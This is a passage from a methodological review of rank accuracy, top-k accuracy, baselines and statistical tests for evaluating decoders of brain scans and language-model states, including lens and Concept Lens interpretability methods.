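When every trial has the same number of candidates, the index equals twice the mean rank accuracy minus 1, so anyone who reports mean rank accuracy has already made this adjustment. For example, a mean rank accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to an index of 0.6. This formula can fail when lists vary in length, because the index gives more weight to trials with more distractors. If a target comes last of two candidates in one trial and first of 1,001 in another, the mean rank accuracy is 0.5 and the index is 0.998.

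Berrendorf and colleagues tested the index on a network that matches entries in a Chinese knowledge graph to entries in an English one. The candidates were only the entries in the test set, so a larger test set meant a longer candidate list. When they tested the same trained network on increasingly large sets, its mean rank rose almost linearly and it ranked the correct entry first less often, but the index hardly changed. They point out that some earlier experiments enlarged the training set step by step and tested on the remaining entries. This shortened the candidate list at each step, so the scores would have improved even if the network had learned nothing more.

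The index corrects only for the length of the candidate list. The six link-prediction methods that Berrendorf and colleagues compared scored 92.5% to 97.7% on a graph of about 15,000 entities and consistently worse on one of about 45,000. Since the index already adjusts for the number of entities, they conclude that something else must make the larger graph harder, such as having fewer links per entity.

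Hoyt and colleagues apply the same idea to top-*k* accuracy. They subtract the chance level, *k*/*N*, and divide by 1 − *k*/*N*, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The fNIRS decoder that put the correct word in the top two of six candidates 49% of the time scores 0.24. The best podcast decoder, which put the correct word in the top ten of about 2,000 candidates 27.3% of the time, scores 0.27.

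Adjusting for chance can also change which dataset a model seems to handle better. Random guessing gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23 with 14 candidates, but less than 0.0003 with 40,559. Hoyt and colleagues tested a model called TuckER on graphs with these numbers of entities. It seemed to do better on the smaller graph when they compared raw mean reciprocal ranks, but better on the larger one when they adjusted for chance.

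These corrections remove the advantage that guessing gets from a short list, but top-*k* accuracy still depends on list length. In the table above, the probability of first place is 36% with 50 distractors and 1.8% with 200. After correction, these become 35% and 1.3%.

### Predicting the score on another list

A researcher who has tested a decoder on 60 words may want to know how it would do on 10,000. For each trial, let *u* be the share of all possible distractors that the target beats. By the formula given earlier, the target comes first against *n* random distractors with probability *uⁿ*. Top-1 accuracy is therefore the average of *uⁿ* over trials, while mean rank accuracy is the average of *u*.

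The average of *u* doesn't determine the average of *uⁿ*. Suppose one decoder's targets beat 90% of distractors in every trial. Another decoder's targets beat all distractors in 80% of trials and half of them in the rest. Both have a mean rank accuracy of 0.9. With nine distractors, their top-1 accuracies are 39% and 80%. With 99 distractors, the consistent decoder almost never ranks the target first, while the uneven one still does in 80% of trials.

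The prediction depends on values of *u* very close to 1, and a short list measures these poorly. A target that beats 99.9% of all distractors comes first among 60 candidates 94% of the time, compared with 99% for a target that beats 99.99%. Among 941 candidates, the figures are 39% and 91%. A small measurement error on the short list can therefore become a large error in the prediction, even if the additional distractors are of the same kind.

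The same arithmetic applies when researchers rank the target among a random sample because the full list is too long. Hoyt and colleagues mention a benchmark that uses 1,001 candidates from a graph of about 80 million entities. If the correct entity would rank 10,000th in the full list, about one in 8,000 entities ranks above it. A random sample of 1,000 distractors includes none of these higher-ranked entities 88% of the time, which puts the correct entity first.

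Sampling can even reverse which of two decoders has the higher top-1 accuracy. A decoder that always ranks the target 10,000th of 80 million has a top-1 accuracy of 88% on samples of this size, but 0% on the full list. A decoder that ranks the target first half the time and at random otherwise has about 50% on both. Mean rank accuracy doesn't have this problem because its expected value is the same for the sample as for the full list. By that measure, the first decoder scores higher on both.

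### A decoder that knows only the category

Suppose a decoder can tell only a noun's category. The candidate list has 941 nouns, and 94 of them belong to the target's category. The decoder ranks those 94 first, in random order, so the target is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 94.

The average rank is 47.5, which gives a mean rank accuracy of (941 − 47.5)/940, or 0.95. The median is also 0.95. The decoder ranks the correct noun first 1 time in 94, or about 1% of the time.

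The category-only decoder's mean of 0.95 is far above the 0.8 or so that the 2009 decoder typically reached on a list of this length. But in 540 trials the category-only decoder would name the target about six times, compared with 26 for the 2009 decoder. Comparing the mean with the median would not reveal this weakness, because the two are equal.

We can see why the score is so high by separating the two kinds of distractor. The target has 93 distractors in its own category and 847 in others. If it beats a share *w* of the distractors within its category and a share *b* of those in other categories, its rank accuracy is

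(93*w* + 847*b*)/940

The category-only decoder has *b* = 1 and, on average, *w* = 0.5. If it could also tell members of the category apart perfectly, its score would rise by only 0.05. The 847 easy comparisons account for 90% of the total, so overall rank accuracy is a poor measure of whether a decoder can distinguish a bear from a wolf.

Researchers can measure *w* directly by ranking each target only among members of its own category. The category-only decoder would then score 0.5. The model in the 2008 noun study scored 62% on pairs of nouns from the same category, so it retained some information that distinguishes nouns within a category.

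### Sentences about the same thing

Pereira and colleagues designed their sentence experiments to include both easy and hard distractors. The second experiment used 384 sentences from short passages on 24 topics, such as musical instruments, with four passages per topic and four sentences per passage.

The table lists the three pairwise accuracies given earlier with the correlations between the sentences' text-derived vectors. These correlations confirm that the sentences in the harder pairs are more alike.

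| Sentences compared | Example | Median correlation between their vectors | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different topics | accordion and butterfly | −0.03 | 0.81 |
| Same topic, different passages | accordion and clarinet | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Same passage | two sentences about an accordion | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A decoder that recognised only the topic would score 0.5 in the last two rows, so the scores of 0.70 and 0.68 are better evidence of detailed information than the 0.81, although they are lower.

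Pereira and colleagues also ranked each sentence among all 384 and found a mean rank accuracy of 0.76. Of a sentence's 383 distractors, three come from its own passage, 12 from other passages on its topic and 368 from other topics. If the decoder's accuracy against the 15 distractors on the same topic fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the overall score would drop by only 0.008. The full ranking could therefore hardly have shown whether the decoder distinguished sentences within a topic.

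The ranking shows that the decoder often failed to get the topic right. A decoder that always ranked the 16 sentences on the correct topic first, in random order, would have a mean rank accuracy of 0.98.

### When near-synonyms rank first

Similar candidates can also make a decoder look worse than it is. Palatucci and colleagues listed bear, fox, wolf, yak and gorilla as the five nouns closest to the decoder's prediction for "bear", and foot, feet, ankle, knee and face as the five closest for "foot". If "feet" had ranked above "foot", the trial would have counted as a miss under top-1 accuracy, although the two words name the same thing.

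The words ranked ahead of "pants" included "clothing" and "clothes", which name its category and are arguably correct descriptions of it. By contrast, "jeep", which ranked ahead of "truck", names a different vehicle.

The lists can also suggest which features the decoder predicted well. For "train", the next four nouns were jet, jail, factory and bus. Jails and trains are very different, but both are large, man-made and have room for people inside. A score would count "jail" and "bus" alike as wrong answers.

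Pereira and colleagues describe the same difficulty with their ranking of 30,000 words, where synonyms, related words and category names may rank above the words in the sentence. They see partial credit as an advantage of rank accuracy when a list has many related sentences, because the score stays fairly high if a sentence similar to the correct one comes first.

Near-synonyms lower top-1 accuracy the most. If the decoder can't tell a target from four of its synonyms, the target will rank first at most a fifth of the time. Its rank accuracy falls by only about 0.002 in a list of 941 candidates, because on average two of the synonyms rank ahead of it.

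One solution is to decide which answers are acceptable and use the best rank among them. The researcher has to decide before seeing the ranked lists, because "clothing" seems a much more acceptable answer for "pants" once it has ranked first. Using the best rank also raises the score expected from guessing, as it did when Pereira and colleagues used the best-ranked word in each sentence. With *m* acceptable answers among *N* candidates, guessing puts the best of them at an average rank of (*N* + 1)/(*m* + 1). With five acceptable answers among 941 candidates, the average rank is 157, which is a rank accuracy of 0.83.

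### Letting the model propose the candidates

In the tests above, researchers supplied the list of candidates. A list of single words or tokens can't include every concept, and a list of all possible phrases would be endless. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents a method called Concept Lens, in which the language model itself proposes candidates.

One prompt requires the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent the concept of a black hole. "Black hole" is two tokens, so the J-lens, which ranks single tokens, can show only parts of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24.

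Concept Lens works in two steps. In the first, it takes tokens from various parts of the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens of a concept. It gives the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and has the model complete the phrase. For example, the model might complete "black" as "black hole". The completions form the candidate list.

The second step gives each candidate a vector. The model reads a text that tells it to remember the candidate and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Concept Lens records the model's states during the sentence about Paris, subtracts the average states for that sentence, and combines what is left into one vector. Since only the candidate changes from one text to the next, this vector should reflect the candidate. The method then converts the vector to suit the layer under study and measures how closely its direction matches that of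 the original state. It scores vocabulary tokens the same way, so phrases and tokens appear in one ranking. A phrase's score does not depend on how likely the model was to propose it.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt describes a concept of two to four tokens without naming it, then asks for a fact about it. The target counts as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer in a range set beforehand for each model. A target missing from the list counts as a miss, whereas "none of these" would be the right answer in an absent-target test.

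For comparison, Gong and colleagues used Template Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had proposed for concepts that span several tokens. It has a fixed list of concepts, and each concept's vector comes from the model's states on 200 texts that lead naturally up to that concept. Gong and colleagues used a list of 38,400 concepts, three times as many as the original.

The table gives averages over the five models.

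| Method | Target in the list | Target in the top ten | Top ten when the target is added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Concept Lens finds more targets than Template Lens mainly because its lists include more of them. Dividing the second column of percentages by the first gives the success rate for targets that were in the list. This rate is 84% for Concept Lens with the J-lens, 88% for Concept Lens with the R-lens, and 84% for Template Lens. Each method covers a different set of targets, but these rates are not evidence that Concept Lens scores its candidates much better.

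### Adding the target by hand

Gong and colleagues separated the two steps by adding the correct concept to every list. Success rates rose steeply, and the gap between the J-lens and R-lens versions almost disappeared. The R-lens had therefore helped mainly by providing better first tokens.

The paper attributes the remaining gap between Concept Lens and Template Lens to how the methods build and score their vectors, but their candidate lists also differ. Both include the model's whole vocabulary, but Template Lens adds 38,400 stored concepts, while Concept Lens adds only its own proposals, which were limited to 25 per prompt in some of the paper's other tests. Template Lens therefore has many more phrases, including near-synonyms, that could rank above the target. Comparing the scoring alone would require giving both methods the same list.

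The success rate with the target added to the candidate set is relevant to a researcher who wants to check for a specific concept. It is less informative about what someone would discover without knowing the answer. Without the targets added, Concept Lens with the J-lens finds well under half of the concepts it can rank in the top ten when they are added.

The model sees the original prompt when it completes a phrase, so it can work out the concept from the text again, whatever the recorded state contains. Gong and colleagues checked this by having the model propose concepts without a first token from the lens. With R-lens scoring, the target then reached the top ten for 47% of prompts on average, compared with 54.5% with the lens's tokens. For Qwen3.6-27B, removing the lens's tokens raised the rate from 40% to 53%.

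They also ranked candidates by how likely the model was to write them after the proposal prompt, a score that does not use the recorded state. For this test they kept only prompts where the model had proposed the target unaided. The likelihood put the target in the top ten 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and Concept Lens did so 85% to 98% of the time. Concept Lens was ahead on all five models, but by only 2 to 14 points on four of them. It also had the advantage of using its best layer, while the likelihood gave a single score. On Qwen3-14B, the likelihood ranked the target first more often, 33% of the time compared with 20% for Concept Lens.

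Swapping states between paired prompts gives stronger evidence that the score depends on the state. Gong and colleagues took two prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts, merged their candidate lists and kept every candidate's vector fixed. They then replaced the state from one prompt with the state from the other. In Qwen3.6-27B, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 69% to 4%. The candidate list stayed the same, so its words could not have caused the drop.

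The two concepts in such a pair may have little in common, so rough information about the subject could be enough to tell them apart. Gong and colleagues therefore also collected 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A pair counts as correct only if each prompt's state matches its own concept better than the other.

| Model | Concept Lens | Average of the concept's token vectors | Concept Lens vectors assigned to the wrong concepts |
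|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 37 | 18 of 37 | 5 of 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 of 37 | 7 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 of 37 | 7 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

The two largest models got 26 and 25 pairs right. Concept Lens therefore uses more than the first token, but it still fails on 30% to 49% of these pairs, even though Gong and colleagues chose layers where it had given a clear signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the token vectors does nearly as well, and a difference of four pairs out of 37 is weak evidence that the more elaborate vectors are better.

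### Hubs

A hub is a candidate that scores well for almost every state, regardless of the state's content. Hubs can arise when a decoder's predictions stay close to the average, because candidates with average descriptions are then always close to the prediction. A regression with a heavy penalty on its weights behaves this way if the data are centred, since its predictions change only slightly from one image to the next.

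The table of five animals from the first section shows the effect. Suppose the decoder ignores the brain image and always predicts the average of the five descriptions, which is 0.6 for fur, 0.8 for a tail, 0.2 for breathing underwater, and 0.4 for both diet and speed. Rabbit is the hub because it is always closest to the prediction, at a distance of 0.75. Dog and cow tie at 0.87, and shark and snail tie at 1.25.

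If the researcher tests all five animals once, with tied candidates sharing their average rank, the ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The mean rank accuracy is 0.5, which is the correct score for a decoder that has learned nothing. If the researcher tests only rabbit, dog and cow but keeps all five as candidates, the mean is 0.75. The decoder still has no information about the brain image, but it always ranks these three animals highly.

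Most lens tests have this second design, because their targets are a small and unusual part of the vocabulary. Suppose a lens gave the same ranking for every state, with the most common tokens first. If all the targets were among the 5,000 most common of 248,320 tokens, every target would have a rank accuracy of about 0.98 or higher. The usual chance level of 0.5 is based on the assumption that a guessing decoder is equally likely to put the target anywhere in the list, which is false here.

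Hubs also push other targets down. If five hubs always take the first five places, no other word can rank higher than sixth, so top-1 accuracy is zero for every other word, but rank accuracy for those words in a list of 941 falls by at most 0.005. Commas and spaces had this effect in the GPT-2 replication mentioned earlier.

Researchers can find hubs by counting how often each candidate reaches the top of the list for unrelated states. The eight lists that Palatucci and colleagues printed show no obvious hub. Only two nouns appear in more than one list. "Bus" appears for "train" and "truck", and "factory" appears for "train" and "house".

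Vector length can also create hubs. The J-lens multiplies the state by each token's vector, so a long vector produces a large score whenever it points even roughly in the state's direction. Concept Lens gives all token vectors the same length before it ranks them against phrases. This doesn't help with a candidate that points in the direction shared by most states, but researchers can correct for that by ranking candidates by how far they exceed their average score over many unrelated states. Those states have to be varied, because if they all came from prompts about animals, subtracting the average would also remove real information that a state concerned an animal.

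### Ties

The optimistic, pessimistic and average rules for ties give very different ranks if many candidates have equal scores. If all 941 candidates in a list have the same score, the three rules rank the target first, last and 471st, respectively.

Papers usually don't state which rule they used, so Berrendorf and colleagues read the published code of link-prediction and matching studies. They found all three rules in use, along with a fourth practice, which is to sort the list and take the target's position as its rank. The rank then depends on the sorting algorithm and the list's original order. If a program puts the correct answer first and its sorting algorithm leaves tied items in their original order, the result is the optimistic rule, even if the programmer didn't intend it. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the average rule because it gives the same result every time and puts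 a decoder with constant scores at chance.

Ties are common when candidates have coarse descriptions. Five yes-or-no questions allow only 32 different sets of answers, so if there are 941 nouns, an average of about 29 would share each set. If the nouns were spread evenly and a decoder predicted every answer correctly, the optimistic rule would rank every target first, which suggests perfect identification. The average rule would rank each target about 15th, which reflects the decoder's inability to choose among the 29.

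Scoring only part of a candidate has the same effect. When Gong and colleagues scored their 37 pairs by the first token alone, both concepts in each pair got the same score. They required a strict preference, so this method got none of the 37 right. That zero follows from the rule and the choice of pairs, so it doesn't measure the model. When they ranked phrases against the whole vocabulary, they used the pessimistic rule so that phrases with the same first token would not benefit from a tie.

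Rounding can also produce ties in a large vocabulary. Language models often compute scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so thousands of tokens may share a few hundred possible scores. A researcher can compute the results under both the optimistic and the pessimistic rule. If the results are close, the choice of rule makes little difference.

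## Baselines and statistical tests

A decoder has a rank accuracy of 0.5 if it is equally likely to put the target anywhere in the list, but few decoders fail in this way. A decoder that has learned nothing about the specific concept may still favour common words, predict something close to the average of its training data, or pick out the right category. Any of these can raise the score above 0.5, so beating 0.5 rules out little more than random ordering.

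Stronger baselines replace 0.5 with the score of a simpler procedure that lacks the information in question.

| Baseline | How to compute it | What a higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Pair each state with another state's target and rank again | A score that comes from the choice of targets, candidates or layers |
| Word frequency | Rank the candidates from most to least common, whatever the state | A decoder that only favours common words |
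| Average prediction | Use the same average prediction in every trial | A generic guess that happens to lie near the targets |
| Category alone | Rank each target only among members of its own category | A decoder that knows only the category |
| Prompt text alone | Ask a model that sees the text but not the state | An answer that anyone could work out from the text |
| Untrained network | Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights | Effects of the network's design or of the decoder |
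| Control task | Train the probe on arbitrary labels | A probe that memorises its labels |

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling works because it breaks the link between states and targets without changing anything else. The average-predicting decoder from the table of five animals scored 0.75 when the targets were rabbit, dog and cow. Its mean score is still 0.75 after we shuffle those three labels, because its prediction never depended on the brain image. The chance level for that test is therefore 0.75, so the decoder does no better than chance.

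A researcher using a lens could compute a shuffled baseline by ranking "spider" in the state from the prompt about the fourth planet, and "Mars" in the state from the prompt about webs. Each word keeps its frequency and vector, so any advantage these give it also appears in the shuffled score.

A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times to measure how much the score varies by chance. If 9 of 999 shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, the *p*-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. The researcher adds 1 to both numbers because the real pairing is one of the possible pairings.

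The shuffle has to come before every step that uses the labels. If the researcher trains the decoder and chooses a layer with the real labels, then shuffles them afterward, only the real score benefits from those steps.

Shuffling the labels cannot rule out that a score comes from an uninteresting property correlated with the state. If a brain region responds to word length, long words will rank well for states recorded from long words, and shuffling the labels will lower the score. To test for finer information, we can shuffle only within categories, swapping "bear" with "dog" but never with "hammer". The shuffled labels then keep the right category, so if the true labels score clearly higher, that is evidence that the decoder can distinguish between animals.

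### Common words and average predictions

Frequency is a particular problem for lenses, because their candidates include commas, spaces and every common word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites evidence that logit lens readouts are biased towards some tokens. A 2026 attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 ran into a similar bias, and it looked successful for a while before it proved unsuccessful.

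The researcher measured how high each lens ranked GPT-2's top next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. On the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix and set the rest to zero, the J-lens did better than the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers.

But the trimmed lens had almost stopped responding to the prompts. Only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and the top five places held only generic filler. The surviving entries came mainly from two dimensions of the residual stream known to have extremely large values. Filler is often the right next token, so a lens that always ranks it highly scores well without reading anything from the state. A fixed list of tokens ordered by frequency would have been a good baseline, since there is no evidence that a lens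 reads the state if it can't outscore that list.

The replication also measured a frequency bias that both lenses share. GPT-2 adds the same constant to a given token's score in every context, and across tokens this constant correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the researcher subtracted it, the rank at the earliest layer fell from 43rd to 910th with the logit lens, and from 2,759th to 40,992nd with the J-lens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the J-lens's new rank is worse than guessing. The logit lens still gave better ranks than the J-lens at every layer.

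The replication is fairly weak evidence against the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Part of the gap also came from how the researcher fitted the J-lens. Leaving out the start of each text improved its median rank in early layers from 8,320th to 408th. The J-lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further ahead, which is stronger evidence against it because it was designed to be sensitive to those tokens.

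Mazaheri's margin over equally common words controls for word frequency within each trial. This is a stronger check than a fixed frequency list because it also detects a state that raises the scores of all rare words together.

The corresponding baseline for a trained decoder is the average prediction. It would be useful in the 941-noun test, where the targets came from the same 12 categories as the training nouns and the distractors came from general lists of familiar nouns. The average description of the training nouns may lie closer to a typical target than to a typical distractor, in which case a decoder that always predicted this average would score above the 50% that Palatucci and colleagues used as chance. A constant prediction cannot explain their whole result, though, because it would put nearly the same nouns at the top of every list, and the lists they printed share almost no nouns.

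Similarity scores need a baseline of this kind too. A model's states tend to have some directions in common, and a concept vector that leans towards one of these will have a cosine similarity above zero with states that have nothing to do with the concept. Zero can therefore be too low a baseline, even though two vectors that point in unrelated directions have a similarity near zero.

A 2026 replication of Lindsey's test, in which a model copies a sentence while told to think or not to think about an unrelated word, changed the baseline for this reason. The researchers understood his layer-by-layer charts to use a baseline of zero. They replaced it with a 95% interval for the similarity between the model's internal state and unrelated concepts, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope". They tested 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. In all 14, the similarity to the word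 rose above this baseline when the model was told to think about it. When the model was told not to, the similarity stayed near the baseline but was often slightly positive.

The main effect therefore holds under a stricter comparison. The smaller effect, that a model represents a word it has been told to ignore, looks less certain in these open models, because a slightly positive similarity may be no higher than that of unrelated words.

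### Test items that resemble training items

As the previous section showed, a decoder that identifies only an item's category can score 0.95 on a long list, so even an excellent overall score doesn't show that a decoder can distinguish items within a category. Decoders are especially likely to identify only the category if the training data contains items closely related to each test item.

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) found an extreme case in two methods that turn fMRI scans into realistic pictures of what a person was looking at. Both use regression to predict features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, from the scans, and then pass those features to an image generator. Both had produced impressive pictures on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of scans.

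Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of the images in that collection and found only about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test images came from the same clusters as the training images, and many closely resembled a training image in subject and layout. On a second dataset, designed with separate training and test categories, the two methods produced realistic pictures of the wrong things, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape.

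The group then ran a ranking test in which the candidates for each test image were the correct image and all 8,859 training images. The predicted CLIP features were closest to the correct image almost 0% of the time. The 60-noun test had the same handicap, because every distractor was a training noun. An older reconstruction method, which members of the group had helped to develop, uses features from a different network, and those features identified the correct image moderately often despite the same handicap.

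Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the decoder after removing the test image's whole cluster from the training data. To decode a skiing picture, for example, they trained only on pictures without skiing. They checked which of the 40 clusters the prediction was closest to. The decoder's accuracy was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing. Yet the same predictions often beat the 50% chance level in two-way choices between the correct image and another test image.

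Both results are possible because a two-way choice depends only on which candidate is closer to the prediction. If a decoder trained without skiing pictures is tested on one, it might predict something like surfing. That is wrong but still closer to skiing than to a giraffe or a bathroom, so skiing is chosen in most comparisons.

Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for how far this can go. Suppose the test set has *k* categories of equal size. The decoder guesses between items in the same category and chooses correctly with probability *q* between items in different ones. With many test items, its pairwise accuracy is

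(1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × *q*

If there are two categories and the decoder always separates them, the accuracy is 75%, as in the earlier example of long and short words. With 40 categories, it is almost 99%. Mean rank accuracy is the same in both cases.

Removing the held-out item's whole category from training is a good control for any held-out ranking test. Mitchell and colleagues did this in 2008, and their model kept most of its advantage over guessing. In the 2009 test, each held-out noun still had four other members of its category in the training data.

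A simulation in the same paper suggests that a decoder needs training data from many clusters to generalise. With few clusters, the simulated decoder never identified a new one, even though it had plenty of training examples, so adding more examples from the same clusters would not have helped. As the number of clusters grew, it began to identify new ones as well as old ones. The number of clusters it needed was roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the feature space. This supports the strategy of Pereira and colleagues, who spread their 180 training words across the whole semantic space.

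### The prompt's text alone

A language model's state depends on the input text, so a decoder could recover the text from the state and compute the answer itself. The result would look the same as if the model had computed the answer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility with two methods in which one language model describes another's activations. The describing model answers a question about the activations, such as which currency a country in the prompt uses. For the baseline, the researchers gave it the original prompt and the question but no activations.

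| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, which fine-tunes the describing model | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which needs no training | 38% | 27% |
| Text-only baseline | 64% | 68% |

These are averages over six kinds of fact. The text-only baseline matched or beat both methods, so the test can't show that either one reads anything the model has added to its input.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then had a language model answer the question from this reconstruction. This method averaged about 64% on Llama, the same as LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the prompt for a capable decoder to answer without using the first model's reasoning. In another experiment, the describing model had knowledge that the first model lacked, and its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge.

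The same baseline works for ranks. A separate model can rank the candidates from the prompt alone, and for the prompt about webs it would surely put "spider" first. No lens could beat that rank, so falling short of the baseline is not a failure. The baseline does show that a capable enough decoder could work out the correct answer. A lens is much less able to do this than a second language model, because it multiplies the state by one fixed matrix. A hit from a lens is therefore better evidence that the state represents the concept, although the matrix includes some of what the later layers usually do.

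When the aim is to detect hidden behaviour, the comparison with text is more direct, because a lens is unnecessary if counting words would find the same thing. A forum commenter reported making this comparison, using a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model silently followed a hint. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 and a simple method that weighted the words in the text scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. This is one person's informal result on one model, but few tests of lenses include such a comparison.

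### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so anything the procedure finds in it must come from the network's design or from the decoder. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses shared on Hugging Face, includes a comparison with a random-weight network. It covers J-lenses computed at 24 points during the open model's training and compares them by cosine similarity.

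The lens of an untrained network had a similarity of 0.509 to the lens of the fully trained one. This similarity comes from the residual stream. Layers add to this vector instead of replacing it, so any change to an early state reaches the end largely intact, whatever the layers have learned. The averaged Jacobian therefore contains the identity matrix plus a learned part. When the author subtracted the identity matrix, the similarity fell to 0.008, so the original score does not show that half the structure existed before training.

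The author also measured how much a lens varies when the model stays the same. Two lenses for the same checkpoint, fitted on different sets of 25 texts, had a similarity of 0.987. If lenses for two different checkpoints are more similar than this, the difference between them could be due to the choice of texts.

Baselines of this kind can also reveal faulty code. The same author wrote four faulty versions of the lens, and all four gave plausible numbers. One version read the state one layer too early and still matched a published lens with a similarity of 0.96. Only the comparison with that published lens revealed the errors.

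### Control tasks for trained probes

An untrained network gives different states for different words, so a probe trained on those states may do well by memorising which word goes with which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from this memorisation.

Their main example was a probe that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so they argued that only the probe could learn them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than probes with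 extra layers, at similar accuracy on the real task.

Later work accepted the need for a baseline but criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but has only one label in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore memorises a list of words and their labels and guesses the most common label for any unfamiliar word, which has little in common with the real task.

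*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that the states may contain information that helps with the control task. For example, they identify the word, which determines the random label.

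*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one can describe the labels using the model's internal states. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes a long description even if the probe gets them all right, so this measure can distinguish two probes with equal accuracy.

Held-out ranking partly protects against memorising. If we randomly shuffled the descriptions of the 60 nouns, a decoder trained on the other 59 nouns could not learn the false description of "bear". Control tasks matter more for probes whose test items include words or concepts from the training data. A lens fitted without labels cannot memorise them.

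### The cost of searching layers

Suppose a researcher ranks 60 candidates at each of 20 layers, and every layer orders them at random, independently of the others. The target has a 1 in 60 chance of first place at any one layer. The probability that it comes first at least once is

1 − (59/60)²⁰ = 0.285

or about 28%. It reaches the top ten at some layer 97% of the time. Its best rank averages 3.4, so a researcher who reported only the best layer for each target would get a mean rank accuracy of 0.96 from pure noise.

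A model's layers are far from independent, because each one makes a limited change to the state it receives. If 20 layers behaved like four independent ones, the chance of at least one first place would be 6.5%, but nobody knows the effective number of independent layers in advance.

Choosing the best layer once for the whole test inflates rank accuracy much less than choosing it separately for each target. With 60 targets and 20 independent layers at chance, the best layer's mean rank accuracy would be about 0.57, which is still high enough to look like a small effect.

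When the vocabulary is large, a word rarely ranks first by chance, but searching over token positions as well as layers can cancel this advantage. A 100-token prompt read at 63 layers gives 6,300 states. If the rankings of 248,320 tokens were random, a given word would reach the top ten for at least one state in up to 25% of such prompts.

Patchscopes also involves a search. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, it inserts the activation at each layer of the describing model, and an answer counts as correct if it appears in any of the outputs. Its average on Llama was 38% with this search and about 12% with one source layer and one destination layer. The choice of source layers also differed between the two figures, so the search may not explain the whole gap.

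One remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the score on another. If the researcher wants to keep the search, the baseline must include it too. The researcher then compares the best rank of "spider" across layers with the best rank of each shuffled target or unrelated word, each taken at its own best layer. Gurnee and colleagues counted a hit "at any layer" for all three lenses, so the rule raised every score but gave no lens an advantage.

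The same reasoning applies to less obvious searches. Shirakawa and colleagues examined two image-reconstruction methods. The developers of one had generated five pictures for each scan and shown the one most like the correct image. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling the values within each voxel, which destroys the information about what the person saw, and still obtained convincing pictures.

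### How many independent observations there are

Once the baseline is right, we need to know how far a score could differ from it by chance. This depends on the number of independent observations, which in many tests is far smaller than it appears.

In the two-way test of the 2009 study, each participant contributed 3,540 comparisons. If these were independent, the standard error at chance would be √(0.25/3,540), or 0.008. But they are not independent, because they all use the same 60 brain images and 60 descriptions. Each image takes part in 59 comparisons, so a poor image for "chair" could make most of those 59 come out wrong.

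A more realistic calculation counts each noun once. When a decoder guesses on a long list, rank accuracy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.289. The standard error of the mean over 60 nouns is then 0.289/√60, or 0.037, which is more than four times the first figure.

Whether we count comparisons or nouns matters for weak results. With the corpus features, the worst participant in the 2009 study scored 56.2%, which is more than seven standard errors above chance if we count 3,540 comparisons but less than two if we count 60 nouns. Palatucci and colleagues conclude that their decoder can tell new words apart for each of the nine participants, but the evidence for this participant with these features is borderline. With the human-rated features, the same person scored 71.9%, which is well above chance either way.

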